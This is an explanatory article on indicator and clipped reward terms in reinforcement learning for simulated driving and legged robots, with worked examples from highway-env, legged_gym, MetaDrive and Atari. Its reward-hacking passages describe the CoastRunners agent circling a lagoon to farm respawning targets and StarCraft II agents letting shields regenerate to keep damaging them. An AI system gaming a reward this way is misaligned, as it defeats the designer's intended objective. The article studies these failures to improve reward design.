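# Clipped and indicator-based rewards in driving and locomotion, and the unintended incentives they create

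## What are indicator and clipped rewards, and why do designers use them?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and over many repetitions shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. Engineers use the method to teach simulated cars to drive and legged robots to walk, often before moving the trained program to a real machine. They also have to write the rule that calculates the score. For driving and walking, it is usually a sum of many small terms, such as a bonus for keeping up speed and a penalty for touching another car.

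Reward sums in driving and locomotion often use indicator terms and clipping. An indicator term adds a fixed amount when a stated condition holds and nothing otherwise. Clipping replaces a value outside a chosen range with the nearest end of that range. Both take about one line of code, and either can change which behaviour gets the most reward, sometimes in ways the designer did not foresee.

### Rewards, returns and the end of an episode

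In a simulated driving task, a program called the agent must drive a car across a town to a destination. At every time step, the agent receives the state (the car's position and speed, the road ahead, the vehicles nearby) and picks an action, such as a steering angle and a throttle setting. It then gets a reward, computed by the reward function, and the next state. An episode is one attempt at the trip. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes the problem this way before reviewing around 100 papers on agents that drive in CARLA, an open-source simulator.

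Training maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the car receives 10 on arrival, −10 for a collision and 0 on every other step, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Arriving after 60 steps is then worth $10 \times 0.99^{60} \approx 5.5$, and arriving after 120 steps about 3.0, so the agent has a reason to hurry even though no reward term depends on speed. A collision after 30 steps is worth about −7.4, and the car also loses its chance of arriving.

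That loss depends on how the episode ends. An episode terminates when an event such as a crash or a fall ends it, and no reward follows. It times out when it reaches its time limit, whatever the agent is doing. In highway-env, a simple simulator of motorway driving, a crash terminates the episode and the time limit is 40 seconds.

The difference between a time-out and a fall also matters inside the training algorithm. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal in simulated episodes of at most 20 seconds. When an episode timed out, they added to the last reward the algorithm's estimate of the rewards the robot would have gone on to earn. When the robot fell, they added nothing. Total reward was roughly 10% to 20% higher with this correction, which means the agent loses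 all future rewards when it falls but not when it runs out of time.

### Indicator terms

Mathematicians write an indicator as a 1 with the condition beside it:

$$\mathbb{1}\{c\} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \text{ is true} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An indicator term in a reward function has the form $w\,\mathbb{1}\{c\}$, where $\mathbb{1}\{c\}$ is 1 when condition $c$ holds and 0 otherwise. The term is a bonus if the weight $w$ is positive and a penalty if it is negative.

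The most common example in driving is the collision penalty. *Tractable Joint Prediction and Planning over Discrete Behavior Modes for Urban Driving* (2024) sets the collision term to −1 if the car hits something and 0 otherwise, and a collision also ends the episode. The reward also has a red-light term, $-\mathbb{1}\{\text{red}\} \times \text{speed}/\text{speed limit}$. This indicator switches on a penalty that varies smoothly with speed, so a car moving at half the limit loses 0.5 (times the term's weight) while the light is red and nothing once it turns green.

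Indicators for walking robots mostly concern contact. The reward in *Architecture Is All You Need* (2025), a study of humanoid walking, counts a foot as on the ground when the force on it exceeds 1 newton, about the weight of a small apple. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025), the indicator depends on whether a foot has hit its target. If both feet that have targets hit them on the same time step, the reward for the pair triples.

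An indicator can also reward the agent for staying upright, which designers call a survival bonus (or alive bonus, or healthy reward). The one-legged hopper in *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) receives 1 on every step while its body tilts between −15 and 30 degrees and its height stays between 0.9 and 2.1 metres. Outside those ranges the bonus is 0 and the episode terminates. Other designers penalize the fall instead. The four-legged robot in *MPC-Injection* (2026) loses 10 on the step that terminates its episode.

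### Clipping, and the three places for it

The formula for clipping a value $x$ to the range from $a$ to $b$ is

$$\text{clip}(x, a, b) = \min(\max(x, a), b).$$

The lower limit $a$ is the floor and the upper limit $b$ is the cap. With a floor of 0 and a cap of 1, a value of 0.7 stays 0.7, while 1.8 becomes 1 and −3 becomes 0.

A designer can clip a single term before adding it to the rest of the reward. *MPC-Injection* rewards the robot for turning at the commanded rate, and clips this term to between zero and the command. If the command is 1 radian per second, turning at 0.6 earns 0.6, and turning at 1.5 earns 1, the same as turning at exactly the commanded rate. Turning the wrong way earns 0, where the unclipped term would be negative. Another term in the same reward function combines clipping with indicators. It uses one indicator per foot to count how many of the four feet match a scheduled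 pattern of contacts. Four matches earn 1, three earn 0.5 and two earn 0. Fewer than two would give a negative value, which is clipped to 0.

Designers can also clip the total reward, after adding up all the terms. A floor, $\max(r, 0)$, leaves a step's total of 0.4 unchanged and raises a total of −0.3 to 0. A cap, $\min(r, r_{\max})$, limits high totals, so with a cap of 1, a step whose terms add up to 1.7 gets a reward of 1.

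The reward can depend on whether the designer clips each term or the total. If a step has two terms, +0.8 and −1.5, its unclipped reward is −0.7. Setting a floor of zero on each term removes the penalty and gives 0.8, while setting the floor only on the total gives 0.

Reward clipping is different from the clipping in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the training algorithm behind much of this work. PPO divides an action's probability under the new version of the agent by its probability under the old one. As Delavari and colleagues describe, it clips this ratio to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ typically 0.1 or 0.2. If an action that turned out well had a probability of 0.10 and the update would raise it to 0.15, the ratio is 1.5, and with $\epsilon = 0.2$ the algorithm gives no credit for any increase beyond 1.2. This limits how far the agent changes in one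 update but does not change the reward function.

### The highway-env reward

highway-env puts the agent's car on a straight road with four lanes and 50 other vehicles. The agent makes one decision per second. In the highway-env source code the default reward starts from a weighted sum of three terms:

$$r_{\text{sum}} = -1 \cdot \mathbb{1}\{\text{crashed}\} + 0.1 \cdot \ell + 0.4 \cdot \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{v - 20}{10},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

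Here $\ell$ is the lane's position, running evenly from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right, and $v$ is the car's forward speed in metres per second. The speed term rises linearly from 0 at 20 m/s (72 km/h) to its maximum of 0.4 at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and the clip holds it constant outside that range.

The sum can run from −1 (a crash in the left-hand lane at 20 m/s or less) to 0.5 (full speed in the right-hand lane). A second step maps that range onto 0 to 1, and a further indicator then multiplies the result:

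$$r = \frac{r_{\text{sum}} + 1}{1.5} \times \mathbb{1}\{\text{on the road}\}$$

Leaving the road therefore makes the reward 0, although by default it does not terminate the episode. Some values for a car on the road:

| Situation | Sum of terms | Reward after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand lane, 30 m/s or faster | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Right-hand lane, 25 m/s | 0.3 | 0.87 |
| Left-hand lane, 25 m/s | 0.2 | 0.80 |
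| Left-hand lane, 20 m/s or slower | 0 | 0.67 |
| Crash, right-hand lane, 30 m/s or faster | −0.5 | 0.33 |
| Crash, left-hand lane, 20 m/s or slower | −1 | 0 |

The current default configuration of highway-env also includes the weights, the speed range and the rescaling. EnvPool, a library that reimplements the simulator to run faster, keeps the same options.

### The legged_gym reward

legged_gym is the code that Rudin and colleagues released with their paper. The robot receives a command, a direction and speed to walk and a rate to turn, and chooses target positions for its joints 50 times per second. The reward adds nine terms:

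| Term | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Following the commanded velocity | $\exp(-\text{error}^2/0.25)$ | 1 |
| Following the commanded turn rate | $\exp(-\text{error}^2/0.25)$ | 0.5 |
| Vertical movement of the body | −(vertical velocity)² | 4 |
| Rolling and pitching | −(angular velocity)² | 0.05 |
| Joint motion | −(accelerations² + velocities²) | 0.001 |
| Joint torques | −(sum of squared torques) | 0.00002 |
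| Changes in joint targets | −(rate of change)² | 0.25 |
| Collisions | −(number of collisions) | 0.001 |
| Foot air time | sum over feet of (air time − 0.5 s) | 2 |

Each weight applies per second, so the code multiplies it by the length of a time step, 0.02 seconds.

The exponential in the first two rows equals 1 when the tracking error is zero and falls towards 0 as the error grows. It gives 0.78 for an error of 0.25 m/s, 0.37 for 0.5 m/s and 0.02 for 1 m/s. The exponential bounds the term without the corner that a clip would create, because its curve flattens gradually.

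Rudin and colleagues count contacts of the knees and shanks as collisions, as well as contacts between a foot and a vertical surface. If the robot's main body touches anything, they count it as a crash and reset the episode.

The code applies the air-time term only when a foot touches down, but the paper's formula leaves out this indicator. *CARO* (2026), a study of four-legged robots with a very similar reward function, includes it explicitly. A foot that lands after 0.7 seconds in the air contributes +0.2 before weighting, and one that lands after 0.3 seconds contributes −0.2. Rudin and colleagues added the term to encourage longer steps, which they thought looked better.

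Suppose the command is 1 m/s straight ahead. The robot walks at 0.75 m/s without turning, each of its 12 joints exerts 20 newton-metres, one knee touches an obstacle, and the remaining terms are zero. The total reward is $0.78 + 0.5 - 0.096 - 0.001 \approx 1.18$ per second, or about 0.024 for the step. The knee contact subtracts only 0.001 from the total. Others use the same form with very different weights. *CARO*, for example, subtracts 1 for each collision, a thousand times as much.

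The last part of the reward is a floor at zero, which the paper's list of terms does not include. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, from the documentation of a later version of the code, shows that the program adds up the weighted terms and then raises any negative total to zero if the designer has left the "only positive rewards" option on. According to LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot.py*, the program adds any termination penalty after this step, so the floor cannot cancel it.

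The floor can matter a good deal early in training. Suppose a robot stands in place when commanded to move at 1 m/s, its turn rate is off by 1 radian per second, and its body bounces at 0.5 m/s. Its total reward is about −0.97. If it bounces at 1 m/s instead, the total is about −3.97. With the floor, the reward is 0 in both cases, even though the second is much worse.

LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot_config.py* turns the reward floor on by default and sets the termination penalty to zero. It also sets PPO's clipping parameter, which is separate from the reward floor, to 0.2. The discount factor is 0.99, which has a stronger effect here than in the car example because the steps are so short. A reward one second ahead counts for about 61% of its value, and a reward ten seconds ahead for less than 1%.

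### Why designers write rewards this way

One reason to use indicator and clipped rewards is that they are bounded. In *Rewards*, the developers of the driving simulator highway-env explain that they rescale rewards to between 0 and 1 by convention, and that normalised rewards have helped in practice when training neural networks. They also forbid negative rewards, because an agent that expects to lose reward on every step may do better by causing a collision to end the episode. They justify rescaling by arguing that shifting and scaling the rewards leaves the best behaviour unchanged. That is true when every episode has the same length, but a crash shortens the episode, so the shift also changes how much risk of crashing is worth taking.

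LeggedGym-Ex favors exponential terms for similar reasons. It advises against using the negative of the error as a reward, because that penalty can grow without limit, and recommends keeping the terms in similar ranges so that no single one dominates. When a simulated robot trips, its joint accelerations can briefly become enormous, and the penalties in legged_gym square them.

Indicators are also practical because the simulator can usually detect the event. It already computes contact forces, so detecting a collision or a fall takes one comparison with a threshold. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a contact of more than 1 newton on the robot's torso resets the episode. In *Shape Your Body* (2026), the trigger is a drop in the robot's height below a set fraction of its normal stance. Safe driving has no such test, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that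 the main safety standards for road vehicles do not define safety in a form that a reward function could use. The simplest substitute is a negative reward on collision and zero otherwise, and the review lists a dozen earlier works that use it.

Designers also want feedback that comes more often than success does. In the example of the car crossing town, an untrained agent almost never arrives, so nearly every episode returns zero or a collision penalty, and the agent has little to learn from. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* describes the usual remedy in another driving simulator: the car earns a reward on every step for movement along its lane towards the destination, and a further reward when the episode terminates. Indicators can have the same problem as the arrival bonus if their events are rare. The footstep study, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and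 Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion*, therefore rewards the robot for moving a foot towards its target as well as for hitting it.

Finally, designers may want to keep the reward simple. The highway-env developers chose not to reward a safe following distance. They expect the agent to learn to keep its distance anyway, because the car in front might brake at any time.

### Shaping rewards, the intended objective and reward hacking

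A reward for moving a foot towards its target is a shaping reward, meaning that it guides learning but does not measure the outcome the designer wants. Moving towards the target is useful only if the foot reaches it. One family of shaping rewards gives each state a number, called its potential, and bases the reward on the change in potential between steps, in a form that provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated humanoid learning to run, notes that most successful robotics work has used simpler shaping terms without that guarantee.

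The intended objective is what the designer wants done, whether or not the reward function expresses it. For the car, it might be to arrive promptly without hurting or frightening anyone or breaking the law. The highway-env reward covers speed, lane and collisions, and its developers write that they do not try to find a reward that yields realistic driving.

Reward hacking means earning high reward through behaviour that the designer did not intend. It differs from ordinary failure to learn, such as a car crashing because it has not yet learned to steer. That car earns little reward and will probably improve with more training, whereas training tends to make a reward-hacking car better at the unintended behaviour.

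It is not always clear whether a behavior counts as reward hacking. Rudin and colleagues report that their robots always learned to trot, but often with oddities such as a dragging leg or an unreasonably high or low body, which they removed by retuning the reward weights. Calling the dragging leg reward hacking is partly a matter of taste, because the robot was following its commands and no reward term penalized dragging a leg.

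## What does an indicator term leave the agent free to do?

Indicator terms leave the agent many free choices, such as dragging a leg, because anything the condition leaves out has no effect on the reward. A collision penalty is the same however hard the car hits, and a near miss incurs no penalty.

### A brush and a violent impact

In MetaDrive's standard environment, a crash replaces the car's entire reward for that step with −5. The penalty is the same whether the car touches a parked vehicle at 5 km/h or hits one at the simulator's top speed of 80 km/h, with 256 times the kinetic energy.

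This matters most when a crash has become unavoidable. Suppose a car is 15 metres behind a stopped lorry and cannot stop in time. MetaDrive rewards distance covered along the lane and, with a small weight, speed. The car covers the same 15 metres whether it brakes or not. Its speed rewards also add up to about the same total, because a slower car earns less per step but takes more steps. Hard braking might turn a fatal impact into a minor one, but it changes the return only through discounting and the reward lost on the final step.

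Different kinds of harm can also carry the same penalty. In ScenarioEnv, the MetaDrive environment where the car follows a recorded trajectory, the default penalty is 1 for hitting a vehicle, an object or a pedestrian, or for touching a solid lane line. The code overwrites the step's reward instead of adding the penalties together, so a car already on a solid line loses no more reward on that step if it hits a pedestrian.

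Designers can instead make a penalty grow with the severity of the violation, as with the red-light term that increases with the car's speed. Menlo's *reinforcement learning reward design*, which documents a humanoid robot called Asimov, lists a penalty on foot forces above about 350 newtons, with a weight of 0.0005. If the weight applies to each newton of excess, the penalty is 0.05 for a landing at 450 newtons and 0.5 for one at 1,350 newtons, whereas a plain contact indicator would penalize both equally.

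### Driving along the threshold

Suppose a reward subtracts 1 on every step with less than 2 metres to the car in front, while other terms subtract 0.1 per step for each metre of gap. The total penalty per step is 1.199 at a gap of 1.99 metres and 0.201 at 2.01 metres. Larger gaps increase the penalty, so the best policy is to follow as close to 2 metres as possible without going below it.

Real gaps vary, because the car in front speeds up and slows down and the agent's own control is imperfect. Let the gap vary from step to step around a target $g$, following a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected cost per step is

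$$C(g) = 0.1\,g + \Phi\!\left(\frac{2-g}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so that the second term is the probability of being too close. The cost is lowest where the two effects balance, at $\phi\big((g-2)/\sigma\big) = 0.1\,\sigma$, with $\phi$ the normal density. For $\sigma = 0.2$ metres this gives a target of 2.49 metres, and the car is too close on 0.7% of steps.

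The agent therefore learns a safety margin, but its size depends on the noise in training. If the gap varies by 0.5 metres on a real road and the agent still aims for 2.49 metres, the car is too close on 16% of steps. An agent trained without noise would aim for almost exactly 2 metres, and even slight disturbances would bring the car too close about half the time.

The penalty also has to be large enough to deter the agent from following too closely. If it is 0.1 instead of 1, the agent loses 0.2 reward per step by keeping 2 metres away but only 0.15, penalty included, by following at half a metre, so it does better to follow closely. The penalty is the same at 1.9 metres as at half a metre, so only the risk of a collision limits how close the agent gets.

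A survival bonus has the same kind of threshold. The one-legged hopper described earlier earns the same bonus with its body tilted 29 degrees as it does upright.

### No direction to improve in

Far from its threshold, an indicator term doesn't reward the agent for getting closer. A car penalised for following too closely gains nothing by backing off from 0.5 to 0.6 metres if both gaps are below the threshold. A robot that gets a bonus for walking faster than 1 m/s earns nothing by speeding up from 0.2 to 0.8 m/s.

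How much this harms training depends on the algorithm. PPO tries slightly random actions and compares the results, so it can learn from an indicator as long as some attempts cross the threshold. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) is more vulnerable because it trains a neural network, the critic, to estimate the return from each action, then shifts the agent's actions in the direction that raises the estimate. An indicator is flat on both sides of its threshold and has no defined slope at the jump, so the slopes DDPG follows may be little more than errors in the critic.

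*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (Na and Lee, 2026) gives a very small example, in which the agent picks a number between −1 and 1 and gets a reward of 1 if the number falls in a narrow interval around 0.5. After training, DDPG's critic varied irregularly across the whole range, and its slopes were noisy.

Na and Lee's alternative, Soft DDPG, adds random noise to each action, uses the critic to score the noisy versions, and moves towards the better ones without using the critic's slope. Averaging over the noise turns the indicator into a smooth bump. For an indicator that rewards actions from 0.45 to 0.55, and with Na and Lee's noise level of 0.2, the average reward is 0.20 at an action of 0.5, 0.12 at 0.3 and 0.009 at 0. At −0.5 it is about one in a million, so an agent that starts there still has almost no signal showing which way to move.

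Na and Lee then took standard simulated tasks, removed the usual rewards and put in discontinuous ones. Their results for the walking and running bodies, as mean return and standard deviation over five training runs, were:

| Body | Replacement reward | DDPG | Soft DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 50 on first passing 0.5, 1.5, 3, 5, 10 and 20 m; −10 for a failure such as flipping over | 191 ± 60 | 272 ± 6 |
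| HalfCheetah | 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 per step, by speed band | 1,599 ± 350 | 1,698 ± 224 |
| Hopper | 5 for each further 0.5 m | 15 ± 4 | 22 ± 9 |
| Walker2d | 2 for each further 0.2 m | 13 ± 4 | 80 ± 47 |
| Humanoid | 3 per step upright and nearly still; 20 per step for sustained fast running | 580 ± 321 | 144 ± 15 |

Soft DDPG also did better on two pendulum-balancing tasks, bringing its wins to six out of seven. Some of these wins are small, and the HalfCheetah difference is well within the spread between runs. Hopper's reward is 10 per metre, apart from a very small survival bonus, so the better agent travelled about 2.2 metres and the worse one about 1.5. The distance increased much more on Walker2d, from roughly 1.3 metres to 8.

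In the Humanoid task, an upright body receives a reward of 3 per step below 0.12 m/s and nothing between 0.12 and 1.6 m/s. Above 1.6 m/s it receives 20 per step, but only after it has held that speed for six steps in a row. A humanoid that starts to walk therefore loses its 3 per step and must accelerate through the whole unrewarded range before it can receive a higher reward. Neither algorithm produced sustained running, since even a total reward of 580 equals only 29 steps at 20 per step.

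Smoothing can also hurt performance. With the original, continuously varying rewards, Soft DDPG did worse than DDPG on five of the seven tasks, including HalfCheetah, where it scored 189 to DDPG's 4,276.

### Counting an event or a duration

A crash in MetaDrive's standard environment is an event. The car loses 5 once, and the episode terminates. MetaUrban, a related simulator for machines that travel on sidewalks, charges for duration instead. According to its documentation, the agent loses 1 on each step in which it is colliding with something, and a collision does not end the episode as it would in MetaDrive. (The documentation's own list of termination conditions still includes crashes. In the code, a setting decides.)

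A per-step penalty grows with how long contact lasts, which may have little to do with harm. With a penalty of 1 per step and 10 steps per second, an agent that scrapes along a wall for two seconds loses 20, while one that hits a pedestrian at full speed and is clear of them one step later loses 1. Once contact has begun, the agent has an incentive to get away quickly, which is sensible when it is scraping a wall but much less so when it has just hit someone.

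Ending the episode avoids this, because the agent has no more decisions to make. But it also prevents the agent from learning from the rest of the drive. SafeMetaDriveEnv, a deliberately dangerous MetaDrive environment, doesn't end the episode after a crash, because constant terminations would make training too hard.

Safety statistics can contain the same confusion. MetaDrive's documentation suggests counting the cars that the agent hits by adding up the crashes recorded at each step, so a single contact that lasts five steps is counted as five cars.

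The total penalty also depends on the length of the time step. The two-second scrape incurs a penalty of 20 at 10 steps per second and 100 at 50. According to LeggedGym-Ex, multiplying every weight by the length of the time step makes rewards independent of it. This is true for terms that apply continuously, but not for one-off events. A foot lands once regardless of the time step, so halving the time step halves the reward for the landing, while the total reward for following the commanded speed stays the same.

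### Farming a repeatable event

If an agent can make a rewarded event happen again, repeating it may earn more reward than finishing the task. Suppose a car gets a reward of 10 for crossing a checkpoint, and the rest of its route has five checkpoints and takes 60 seconds. Driving on earns 50, or 0.83 per second. If the car is rewarded every time it crosses the checkpoint behind it, and can reverse and cross it again in 4 seconds, shuttling back and forth earns 2.5 per second until the episode ends.

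The best-known real case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game on which Dario Amodei and colleagues trained an agent in 2016. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, retells the story. A human player understands that the aim is to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, as was standard for video games. They had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games and had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

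The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappeared after being knocked over. It learned to turn in a large circle there, timing its movement to reach the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course normally.

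Hitting a target is an indicator event. The same scoring rule might have worked well on a course where each target appeared only once. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have circled if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or the track had no lagoon. They conclude that a designer cannot judge a reward function without examining the environment.

They report a close parallel in the strategy game StarCraft II, where agents earned reward for damaging enemy units. One type of enemy has shields that regenerate, and the agents learned to stop short of destroying these units, wait for the shields to recover and then damage them again.

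A simple fix is to reward each event only once, as Na and Lee do in several of their discontinuous rewards. In their MountainCar task, a car in a valley must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. The car receives 10 for first reaching a point on the back slope, 20 for first reaching a point further forward, and 100 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. A direct success therefore yields 130, minus a tiny penalty per step. If the two intermediate rewards were repeatable, five swings reaching both points would yield 150, and the car would do better to stay in the valley.

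Giving each bonus only once makes the reward depend on history. The same position and speed may produce a reward of 20 on one visit and nothing on the next, and an agent that cannot observe which bonuses it has already collected may find this hard to learn.

### The foot air-time term

A walking robot's feet land over and over, so any reward for landing is open to the same kind of farming. A fixed bonus per touchdown would pay a robot to patter on the spot. legged_gym's air-time term, with its 0.5-second threshold, is more careful. Added up over an episode, it comes to

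$$w\,(A - 0.5\,N),$$

where $w$ is the weight, $A$ is the total air time of all completed steps in seconds and $N$ is the number of touchdowns. The robot earns reward for time in the air and pays a fixed fee for each landing. Pattering makes $N$ large and loses reward.

Every step shorter than half a second loses reward, but a foot that never leaves the ground does not, so other terms have to make stepping worthwhile. In the reward used by Rudin and colleagues, the penalties on torque, joint motion and changes in joint targets cannot encourage stepping, since they are all smaller for a robot that stands still. The incentive has to come from the terms for following the command, which give at most 1 per second for velocity and 0.5 for turning.

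For a trained robot, the reward for tracking the commanded velocity easily outweighs the air-time penalty. The air-time weight is 2, multiplied by a time step of 0.02 seconds, so $w = 0.04$. Suppose the robot trots with each foot spending 0.3 seconds in the air and 0.3 on the ground. Each landing lowers the reward by 0.008, and the four feet land 6.7 times per second in total, for a loss of about 0.053 per second. If the command is 1 m/s, following it perfectly earns 1 per second, and standing still earns 0.02.

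Below a commanded speed of about 0.12 m/s, the robot earns more by standing still than by trotting. At 0.1 m/s, for example, standing still earns 0.96 per second for velocity, and perfect tracking would add less than the trot's air-time penalty takes away. LeggedGym-Ex's example code switches the air-time term off for commands of 0.2 m/s or less and lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 seconds, so this trot would incur no penalty at any speed.

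An untrained robot has a harder time because its first steps are short and barely move it. The exponential tracking term is nearly flat far from the target, so going from 0 to 0.1 m/s under a 1 m/s command adds only 0.02 per second, which is less than even the trot loses in landing penalties. If each foot spends 0.1 seconds in the air and 0.1 on the ground, the penalty rises to 0.32 per second, and the robot must reach almost half the commanded speed before moving earns more than standing. Long steps at the right speed still earn the highest return, but a robot that improves gradually may first have to pass through gaits that earn less than standing.

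One user of the robot-training library Isaac Lab seems to have met this problem. In the online discussion *How to tune feet_air_time weight for reward*, the user reports that a four-legged robot would not take a single step in simulation with the air-time reward on. Without it, the robot moved but barely lifted its feet. Raising the weight did not help, as expected from the arithmetic. Lowering the threshold should have helped if landing penalties were the only problem, but it did not, so something else was probably wrong too. The account includes no settings or data.

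The term also leaves the gait largely unspecified. It rewards time in the air regardless of the foot's height, and it scores each foot separately. A robot could hold one leg up for five seconds, tap the ground and collect a reward of 0.18, or drag one leg and incur no landing penalties for it. Rudin and colleagues do not attribute their robots' dragging legs to this term, however. When they applied the same method to Cassie, a two-legged robot, they had to add a reward for standing on a single foot before it would walk.

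### Softened indicators

The DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used set of simulated control tasks, has a standard way to soften an indicator. *dm_control* (2020), the paper on its software, describes a function called tolerance, which equals 1 inside a range from $l$ to $u$ and falls off gradually outside it:

$$\text{tol}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } l \le x \le u \\ s(d/m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

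Here $d$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearer end of the range and $m$ is a margin the designer chooses. The function $s$ starts at 1 and falls to a chosen value $v$ at the edge of the margin. In the linear version with $v = 0$, $s(z) = \max(0,\, 1 - z)$. In the bell-shaped version, $s(z) = v^{z^2}$, which never reaches zero. Without a margin, tolerance is an ordinary indicator. The result always lies between 0 and 1, so designers can average or multiply several of these terms and stay in that range.

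For the following car, the range could start at 2 metres, with no upper limit and a linear margin of 1 metre. The term would then be 1 at any gap of 2 metres or more, 0.9 at 1.9 metres, 0.5 at 1.5 metres and 0 at 1 metre or less. Within the margin, a smaller gap now earns less reward, which gives the agent a signal to widen it.

Softening the penalty can make violations more common. With a weight of 1, and the same noise and reward lost per metre of gap as before, the best target is 2.26 metres, which leaves the car too close on exactly 10% of steps. The hard penalty led to a target of 2.49 metres and violations on 0.7% of steps. The violations under the softened penalty are shallow, about 9 centimetres on average, and the agent accepts them because they reduce its reward only slightly. That is probably fine if 2 metres is a rough preference, but the hard penalty is better if it is a legal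 limit.

The linear version is flat outside the margin, like an indicator, so gaps of 0.9 and 0.1 metres earn the same reward. The bell-shaped version slopes everywhere, but with $v = 0.1$ its value two margins away is only 0.0001.

The margin therefore has to extend to the agent's starting behaviour. *Nested Mixture of Experts* (2020) does this by using a linear margin of 2 m/s for a hopper that should move at 2 m/s or faster. The speed term is 0 at rest, 0.5 at 1 m/s and 1 from 2 m/s upwards. The same reward keeps a hard indicator for height, so a hopper whose torso drops from 0.70 to 0.69 metres receives no reward, however well it is moving.

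A wider margin gives the agent more guidance but also rewards it for doing less. In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Quadruped Locomotion*, Bhattasali, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot with a tolerance reward whose lower margin was twice the target speed. The reward rises linearly from 0, when the robot moves backwards at the target speed, to 1, when it moves forwards at that speed, so a robot that stands still receives half the maximum.

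The flat top also lets the robot exceed its target speed. It gets the full speed reward anywhere between the target and twice the target, so a robot that should walk at 0.5 m/s loses no reward by going at 1 m/s. Bhattasali and colleagues report that when the gait was not fixed in advance, the robot usually learned to bound, the fastest gait, even for slow targets. They fixed the gait by hand to prevent this.

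A tolerance on speed does not determine how the robot moves, either. The same researchers compared three training runs of a standard neural network on the slow, flat task. One robot learned a good walk, one limped, and one shuffled along the floor. These differences were obvious in the videos and in plots of when each foot touched the ground, but not in the performance curve, which averaged ten runs.

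## How does clipping change what the agent maximises?

Clipping makes a reward flat outside its limits, like the top of the tolerance reward, so differences between values beyond the same limit don't affect the return. The clearest evidence of the effects comes from video games, where for several years the standard agents were trained with every reward clipped.

### Counting rewards in Atari games

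DeepMind's 2015 deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play a wide range of Atari 2600 games with one algorithm and one set of training settings. Its reward on each step was the change in the game's score. A point in Pong adds 1 to the score, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can add 1,600, so the designers clipped each reward to between −1 and 1 to make the same settings work across games.

In most of these games the non-zero rewards are at least 1 in size, so after clipping the agent gets 1 for any gain and −1 for any loss. Apart from discounting, its return is the number of gains minus the number of losses. The agent therefore optimises the frequency of rewards rather than their sum, as *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out. The paper gives the value of a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man as 25 points. Suppose the player can eat either a 1,600-point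 ghost or five pellets in the same time. The ghost would add 1,600 points to the score and the pellets only 125, but with clipping the agent would get a reward of 1 for the ghost and 5 for the pellets.

Pop-Art, an alternative to clipping, leaves the rewards unchanged and rescales the network's prediction targets. The algorithm keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the returns it learns from, and the network predicts $(\text{return} - \mu)/\sigma$. Changing $\mu$ or $\sigma$ would shift all the network's predictions, including the correct ones, so the algorithm adjusts the network's last layer at the same time to cancel the shift. A ghost is still worth 64 times as much as a pellet, and the network still works with numbers of ordinary size.

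Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a later version of DQN with each method on 57 games, for 200 million frames per game, and compared the unclipped scores. The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32 games. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%, the median difference was +0.4% and the mean +34%. Results varied widely by game, with Pop-Art scoring much higher in Centipede and Gopher and much lower in Video Pinball and Star Gunner. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent got the same reward for eating a ghost as for eating a pellet, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored more.

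In Time Pilot, however, the clipped agent scored more than the Pop-Art agent in the long run. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and opens the next level, while the clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the result to the discount factor of 0.99, which limits both agents to rewards within the next dozen or so seconds. The Pop-Art agent was maximising the actual score, but over too short a period, and the clipped agent's simpler objective happened to work better in this game.

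Pop-Art changes both how the network learns and what it maximises, so comparing scores alone cannot separate the two effects. The agent's choices about the ghosts and the mothership are better evidence, because one would predict them from the change in reward.

### Small losses and rare treasures

Clipping did more damage in Pitfall, a game with 255 rooms and only 32 treasures. A treasure is worth 2,000 to 5,000 points, and many ordinary mishaps deduct a few points, sometimes only one. Suppose a route to a 2,000-point treasure includes 20 one-point mishaps. The route scores 1,980 points, but its clipped return is 1 − 20 = −19, which is worse than the 0 for standing still.

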